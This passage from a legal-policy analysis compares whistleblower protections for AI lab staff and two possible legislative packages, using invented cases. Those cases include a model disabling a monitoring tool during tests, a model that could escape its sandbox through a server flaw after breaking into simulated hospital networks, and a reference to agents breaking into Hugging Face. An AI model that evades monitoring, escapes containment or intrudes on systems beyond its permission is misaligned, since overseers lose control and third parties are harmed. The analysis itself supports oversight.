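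For AI staff, the most serious gap is still that the immunity requires a suspected violation of the law. It covers reports about Katyal's biased algorithms fairly well, because discrimination is often illegal. But if a researcher tells the attorney general about a dangerous model that breaks no law, her company could obey SB 53 by keeping her on and still sue her over the secrets she disclosed. A court might well be hostile to such a lawsuit, but the threat of one could be enough to stop her from reporting.

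The immunity leaves several other things exposed:

- **Other claims.** It covers only trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. It also does not prevent dismissal.
- **Unlawful access.** An employee who breaks into a restricted system for evidence can be liable for the break-in.
- **Mixed purposes.** Because of the word "solely", a company could challenge a report that the employee also used to help a competitor.

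Criminal charges are less likely than a lawsuit. Federal trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must show that the person intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. An honest warning to a public official should not meet that test.

### Reporting, refusing and stopping

The right to report, the right to refuse work and the right to stop a project are different, though people on both sides sometimes write as if protecting a whistleblower gave her power over the project. An employee with a right to report can pass information to certain people without punishment, but the project continues unless someone with authority decides otherwise. A right to refuse would let her decline to do the work herself and keep her job, though the company could give the work to a colleague. A right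 to stop a project would let her overrule the company.

Anti-retaliation law mainly protects the right to report, though some statutes add a narrow right to refuse. California's section 1102.5 protects employees who refuse to take part in something that would violate the law. New York's section 740 goes further by also protecting refusal to take part in an activity that the employee reasonably believes is a substantial and specific danger to the public. Neither SB 53 nor the Grassley bill in Congress includes a right to refuse dangerous work that is legal.

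None of these laws lets an employee stop a project. Workers who have that power usually get it from safety rules for their industry or from their employer. Federal rules for offshore oil and gas, for example, require operators to let workers stop a task that creates an imminent danger. No comparable federal rule covers training AI models.

Achiam imagined a safety employee announcing that she would "scuttle" a launch. Under SB 53 she can report the launch, but only her managers, a court or a regulator with the necessary power can stop it. This weakens the claim that whistleblower law takes research decisions away from developers. The distinction also matters to staff, because an employee who assumes that the law protects her refusal to work as well as her report could lose her job.

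### A disputed training run

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco plans to train its next model by a method that improves its abilities but makes its reasoning harder to read. In small trials, a model trained this way switched off a monitoring tool in 6 of 200 tests. A safety researcher whose job is to assess such risks thinks a full-size version could escape the company's control, and wants to postpone the training run. Her managers have seen the results but believe an isolated computing cluster and regular checks make the risk acceptable, so they approve the run.

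She does not have to wait for a release to report the danger, because SB 53 covers risks from developing a model as well as from deploying it. But she needs reasonable cause to believe that the run creates a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The trials are good evidence that the method weakens monitoring, but weaker evidence that the run could cause a disaster as large as SB 53 requires. A court might therefore decide that she and her managers simply disagreed about the science.

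Staff could more easily report a violation. The company may have broken a promise in its published safety framework to investigate any monitoring failure before a larger training run, or falsely told the public that none of its models had ever evaded monitoring. Otherwise there may be no violation, because SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally, but does not specifically require a review before training.

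She can report to a manager with authority over her, to another covered employee who can investigate, or through the anonymous channel. She can also go to the attorney general or a federal authority without telling the company first. If she is reporting only a danger, the trade-secret immunity may not apply, so she would be wise to describe the test results and leave out the code and the details of the training method. If she suspects a violation, she can safely include the secrets the official needs to investigate it, as long as she sends them in confidence.

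| What she does | Is she protected? | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the danger to her manager or the attorney general | Yes, if she has reasonable cause | Start the run anyway |
| Sends the results to a private evaluator without permission | Probably not | Discipline her for breaching confidentiality |
| Refuses to help with the run | Only if taking part would violate the law | Otherwise reassign or dismiss her |
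| Shuts down the run without authority | No | Dismiss her, and perhaps sue |

The company can still reject her advice, keep its schedule and withhold the method from the public. It can also ask other experts to check her conclusions, and publish a reply if the dispute becomes public.

A developer cannot punish a researcher for making a protected report, such as one to the attorney general. If it moves her to another project the next day, it may have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have moved her anyway. Her managers may say that they no longer trust her with the project's secrets. That is understandable, but if they stopped trusting her because she made the report, they have admitted that they moved her because of it.

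## The laws applied to the same employees, and terms that could be negotiated

An invented case shows how differently these laws treat the same warning. A large frontier developer in San Francisco, with an office in London, is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. The test computers are supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the server that supplies their software has a flaw that the model could escape through. In earlier tests, the model broke into copies of hospital and power company networks without human help. It has not escaped. The company has broken no law, because it promised only "appropriate isolation" in its published safety framework.

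Four people notice the flaw:

- an evaluator in California, whose job is to assess the model's risks;
- a product engineer in California, who uses the same server for other work;
- a self-employed contractor in California, whom the company pays directly to test the model;
- a researcher employed in the London office.

Each tells the manager in charge, who decides to finish three more weeks of tests before fixing the flaw. The three in California then write to the US Justice Department, and the London researcher writes to the UK's AI Security Institute. The company dismisses all four.

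### Who would be protected

| Law | Person | Concern | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The evaluator | Arguably, if an escape could cause a catastrophe | Manager and Justice Department |
| California's section 1102.5 | The evaluator and the engineer | No, because nobody has broken a law | Manager and Justice Department |
| New York's section 740 | Nobody, but all three Californians if they worked in New York | Probably | Manager, then Justice Department |
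| The Grassley bill, if Congress passed it | The evaluator, the engineer and the contractor | Probably, because the manager put off the repair | Manager and Justice Department |
| Federal contractor law | The evaluator and the engineer, if the company has a federal contract | Probably | Justice Department, and the manager if handling misconduct is part of his job |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Nobody, but all four if they worked in the EU | Only if a breach of the AI Act is very likely | The company's reporting channel, a national authority or the AI Office |
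| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | The London researcher | Probably, if an escape is likely to endanger someone's health or safety | Manager, and the AI Security Institute under stricter conditions |

SB 53 covers only the evaluator, and she could still lose a claim under it. She needs reasonable cause to believe that an escape could reach the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If she expects ten hospital patients to be hurt, her warning doesn't qualify. Yet the company would have to report the escape to the state afterward if it injured anyone, because the definitions reprinted by FindLaw treat such a loss of control as a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes SB 53 for requiring companies to report these incidents without protecting people who warn that one may happen.

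The engineer's best hope is federal contractor law. She would also have a claim under section 1102.5 if the company had promised a specific kind of isolation in its safety framework, because breaking that promise would violate SB 53. Congress could also help her by requiring developers to contain the models they test. The flaw might then violate federal law, in which case section 1102.5 would protect her without any change to whistleblower law. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI to a bill called the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

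The contractor has the least protection. The U.S. Code's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* covers employees of federal contractors and subcontractors, but she is not employed by any company. She would be somewhat better protected on a staffing agency's payroll. Under the text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an "employer" can include a company that uses workers supplied by another firm, so she might be able to sue the developer, though she too would need a violation to report.

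Under the laws now in force, the London researcher's report to her manager is probably the safest of the four. Her letter to the AI Security Institute is riskier, although the institute is the body best able to understand it.

The Americans have a similar problem. All five American laws in the table cover reports to the Justice Department, but its lawyers may not know what to do with a warning about a software server. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would know, and it should count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. But it is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency, so a report to it may not qualify under the Grassley bill. Contractor law would cover such a report only in some cases, such as when the center's officials manage the contract.

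### What double back pay would restore

Suppose the evaluator earned a $400,000 annual salary, spent two years out of work, and had $2 million in unvested equity that would all have vested in that time. She has lost $800,000 in salary and $2 million in equity, or $2.8 million in total. Under the Grassley bill she would receive double back pay, but the bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity. The table excludes interest and legal costs, and its figures are based on an unchanged share price.

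| How the court treats her equity | Award | Compared with her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | $1.6 million | $1.2 million less |
| Adds it once, as compensatory damages | $3.6 million | $0.8 million more |
| Counts it as back pay and doubles it | $5.6 million | $2.8 million more |

On the reading least favorable to her, double back pay restores 57 percent of what she lost, while ordinary back pay without equity would restore 29 percent. Gitau and colleagues call a remedy that covers only 20 to 30 percent of the harm inadequate. They also note that courts have treated damages for lost equity as speculative and dependent on the facts of each case.

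Her loss also depends on the vesting schedule. If the equity vested evenly over four years, only $1 million would have vested while she was out of work. Her loss so far would be $1.8 million, and $1.6 million would nearly cover it. She could earn the other $1 million by going back to work. If she can't go back, perhaps because the team no longer exists or nobody there will speak to her, she loses that too unless the court compensates her for it. Gitau and colleagues suggest accelerated vesting, which would give her the remaining equity at once.

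A rising share price widens the gap. If the shares doubled in value from $2 million to $4 million while she was away, an award of $1.6 million would cover only a third of her loss. The bill doesn't specify the date on which a court should value the shares.

She could recover more under New York's older law than under the narrowest reading of the federal bill. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022), the text of section 740, allows a court to award "lost wages, benefits and other remuneration". If stock counts as remuneration, she could recover the full $2.8 million, though without any doubling. But the court can make her pay the company's legal fees if her claim had no basis. In California, section 1102.5 adds a penalty, paid to the employee, of up to $10,000 per violation, or less than half a percent of her loss.

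The contractor has no equity to lose. If she earned $30,000 a month and had two months left on her contract, double back pay might come to $120,000. Most of her loss could be future contracts from this company or from others that heard about the dispute. The Grassley bill forbids blacklisting, but she would have to prove that it happened.

### What each side wants

The usefulness of a new law or agreement would probably depend on eight terms. Views vary among staff and among developers, so the table gives the positions that each group's advocates have usually taken or would be likely to take.

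| Term | Staff | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Everyone with inside access, including contractors and evaluators | Employees in defined safety jobs |
| Danger threshold | A substantial and specific danger | A violation of law, or another bright line |
| Recipients | Any relevant official, and the public as a last resort | A few officials who can keep secrets |
| Confidentiality at the regulator | Their names stay hidden from the company | Their secrets stay hidden from competitors |
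| Internal reporting first | Optional | Required, with time to investigate |
| Remedies | Lost equity, visa protection and a quick return to work | Predictable costs |
| Rewards | A share of any fine | None, or only after an internal report |
| Preemption | States stay free to add protections | One national rule |

Developers probably most value control over where their information goes. When OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, it said that its work depended on "a high degree of trust", according to an Associated Press report. The researchers had said that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals was discouraging open disagreement about safety. Staff probably most value the terms on the danger threshold and remedies, because a person who misjudges the threshold depends on a court for a remedy.

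These priorities differ enough to allow some good trades. Confidentiality is the easiest to agree on, since an official can keep an employee's name from the company and the company's secrets from everyone else. The Institute for Law & AI points out, however, that California's SB 53 has no rules on anonymity or confidentiality for people who report to the attorney general.

Coverage is harder, but careful drafting could prevent years of litigation. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department's narrow readings of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under it, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to these subsidiaries in 2010, eight years after passing it. An AI law that named subsidiaries and affiliates would avoid this gap with little burden on honest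 companies.

Developers could also agree to protect whistleblowers' relatives without giving up much. In the San Francisco Bay Area, spouses often both work in AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and fear for a spouse's job can keep someone quiet. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against an employee because a family member made a protected report, but it doesn't help if the report was about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 has no rule against retaliating over a family member's report.

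The sides would disagree more sharply over a required period of internal reporting. Half of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied reported first to someone outside the organization. A strict rule would have left them unprotected or forced them to warn the organization before anyone else knew about the problem. But without such a rule, a developer might first learn of a flaw from a government letter, too late to fix it quietly.

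Gitau and colleagues propose a more radical trade, arguing that protection for going public could be an alternative to heavier regulation. Companies would be free to innovate, and staff could alert people when a risk arose. Some developers might like that freedom. But the public can't fix a flaw in a test server, and a newspaper article about it could show an attacker where to look. The trade seems better for dangers that customers can avoid, such as a product that gives bad medical advice.

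### What happens without an agreement

Each side's bargaining power depends on what it faces if talks fail. Staff would be left with existing laws, which give the engineer and the contractor little or no protection. Staff can still threaten to leak, and the threat has some force because firing a leaker doesn't recover the secret, but few people will risk $2 million and a lawsuit to carry it out.

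Developers have a more comfortable alternative in the short run, because current law places little burden on them and they can improve their own policies whenever they like. Over a longer period, they risk more states following California and New York with different rules, and they risk a disaster. Sayidali and colleagues observe that Congress wrote its whistleblower laws for finance only after a catastrophe had happened and nobody had spoken up. If developers block a moderate law now, angry legislators may write a harsher one after a disaster.

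Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the Grassley bill in a long line of laws for single industries, including a 1978 law for nuclear workers and a later one for airline workers. This suggests AI staff will eventually get a federal law, though it gives little indication of when.

Governments can legislate without the companies' consent, which gives them more power than staff have. But governments need the companies' help to test models and learn about incidents, and may also be their customers. If talks fail, an official may hear about the test server only after the model has used it.

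Developers therefore have little reason to concede much today without getting something in return, which helps explain why lawmakers have tied staff protections to preemption. A serious incident or several new state laws would weaken the developers' position.

### A package built on confidential reports

The first workable package would protect many more people and dangers, and in return would keep reports out of public view:

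- The law covers employees, contractors and outside evaluators who have written permission to use a non-public model.
- It protects anyone who reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger, whether or not anyone has broken a law.
- Reports go to the company or to a secure office at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which must protect both names and secrets.
- The company gets ten working days to respond before staff go to that office, but only while it suspends the activity they reported. Staff can go at once if they reasonably fear retaliation or a cover-up.
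- The company can't sue over confidential information that someone reasonably needed to include in a report. Model weights and public disclosures stay outside this immunity.
- Courts add lost equity to double back pay once, without doubling it.
- There are no rewards and no preemption.

In the invented case, the manager could pause the hacking tests and have two weeks to repair the server without any official learning of the problem. If he continued the tests, all three Californians could go to the government that day. The company would still decide what to do with its research, but it would lose its period of privacy if it carried on.

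The main drawback for staff is that they would give up protection for going to the press, even if the secure office ignored them. They would also have to trust officials they have never met, and a small team's reports might still reveal who wrote them. Developers would have to accept reports from many more people and some interruptions to their research. If the company fired the evaluator anyway, it would owe her $3.6 million, compared with $1.6 million under the narrowest reading of the Grassley bill. For a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue, $3.6 million is about 0.07 percent of that revenue, so the interruptions would probably cost more than the payouts.

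This package would work better if employees received good notice of their protections. The University of Maine System gives staff on federal contracts and grants a notice, *Enhancement of Employee Whistleblower Protection* (2019), explaining which reports the law protects. It is a model for federal contractors, and an AI company could give its staff a similar notice that includes the secure office's address.

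### A package built on one national standard

The second package would give developers preemption and charge a higher price for it:

- Federal law replaces state whistleblower rules written specifically for frontier developers. General laws such as sections 1102.5 and 740 survive.
- Large developers must run an anonymous channel like the one SB 53 requires, open to contractors as well.
- Staff can report a substantial and specific danger to federal or state officials immediately, without telling the company first.
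- Developers have a legal duty to contain the models they test and to follow their published safety frameworks, with large fines for violations.
- Whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of any fine.
- Equity counts as back pay, so courts double it.
- Preemption ends after three years unless Congress renews it, while the staff protections are permanent.

In the invented case, the manager's decision to keep testing might now violate the containment duty. If the government fined the company $20 million, the evaluator could receive $2 million to $6 million, plus up to $5.6 million if the company had dismissed her. Sums this large would give an employee a strong reason to report a hidden flaw and a company a strong reason to fix it first.

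In exchange for their single rule, developers would accept real duties, large fines and the loss of any guaranteed time to respond. Rewards might also make colleagues suspicious of each other, since a tester could profit from a flaw that a teammate had caused. For three years, staff would lose the chance of better state rules. They would also depend heavily on federal officials, because a duty that nobody enforces produces no fines and therefore no rewards. Someone who reported a danger that broke no rule would be protected from retaliation but receive no reward.

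The first package fits the original warning better, because it doesn't depend on anyone having broken a rule, and it avoids the dispute over preemption. The second would probably uncover more deliberate violations. Legislators could begin with the first and add duties and rewards later, once there is a regulator able to judge the reports.

Gitau and colleagues also want managers who knowingly retaliate to face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. They expect few prosecutions and hope the threat alone will deter managers. Developers would surely fight this hard, so in either package advocates might get more for staff by trading this demand for clear rules on equity and visas.

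Neither package would reliably protect the London researcher, whose contract is under British law. She would still need British ministers to make the AI Security Institute an official recipient.

### Who is missing from the talks

Only governments and companies took part in some of the most important recent negotiations. In August 2026 the White House worked with AI companies on secret safety measures, and the companies offered ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* (Tucker, 2026). Company leaders signed the public accord in September. There is no public sign that anyone in either negotiation represented the staff who would have to report problems. Both sides had good reason to take part, but it is staff who could lose their jobs or visas if the terms are bad.

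The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 provides a more open model in American law. It lets a federal agency form a committee of the groups that a planned rule would significantly affect and try to reach consensus on the text. The agency must announce the committee in advance, and people who think nobody on it represents them can apply to join. The Act covers only agency rules, so it did not apply to the accord. But if Congress passed the Grassley bill, the Labor Department could use this process to write detailed rules for AI complaints.

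Research on negotiated rulemaking gives mixed support for this. *Assessing Consensus* (1997), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, found that the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules took about as long as its other rules and did not lead to fewer lawsuits. A 2000 interview study by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin found that participants in negotiated rulemakings were more satisfied, and felt they had learned more, than participants in ordinary ones. Staff therefore probably wouldn't speed up an agreement, but they could improve it by pointing out, for example, that only five people can see a certain test result, so a report about it would not really be anonymous.

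Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite make a stronger case for a third party in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They worry that a regulator and a company that bargain repeatedly will become too comfortable with each other. They propose giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations, and the same power to sue. AI developers would object, with some reason, to sharing secrets with such a group. But a representative who saw the terms of an agreement and a summary of how the company handled reports could still do much of the group's work without seeing any model weights.

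Taking part in negotiations doesn't guarantee a good result. Civil society groups took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice, and advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, but the final versions of both gave staff less protection than earlier drafts.

So far, AI staff have had most of their influence from outside the negotiations. The Office of Senator Coons gave restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the federal bill, and Chuck Grassley's office cited the senator's 2024 letter to OpenAI about such agreements. This influence depends on people willing to take large personal risks, as Kokotajlo did, and it ends before anyone writes the final text.

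Outside groups have done more of the detailed work. Supporters of the Grassley bill in June 2025 included the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, and Working Partnerships USA, a California group with roots in the labor movement. Fisher Phillips reports that the supporters' letter cited retaliation and nondisclosure agreements. AIWI also helps individuals through its Third Opinion service, which lets an insider put a question anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. These groups know the law well, but AI staff did not elect them as their representatives.

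Unions could give staff a more direct voice, though they have had little part in these negotiations. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly over sales of AI to the military. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union, but it excludes supervisors and independent contractors. The Act would probably cover employees who jointly ask for better protection from retaliation, but it might not cover a petition that is only about the danger of a model.

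Choosing representatives would still be difficult, because the four people in the invented case want different things. The evaluator needs a lower danger threshold, while the engineer may care more about the value of her shares and worry about leaks. The contractor wants any coverage at all, and employees might give up that demand in exchange for better terms for themselves. Separate seats for safety staff, other employees and contractors would make it harder for them to do so unnoticed.
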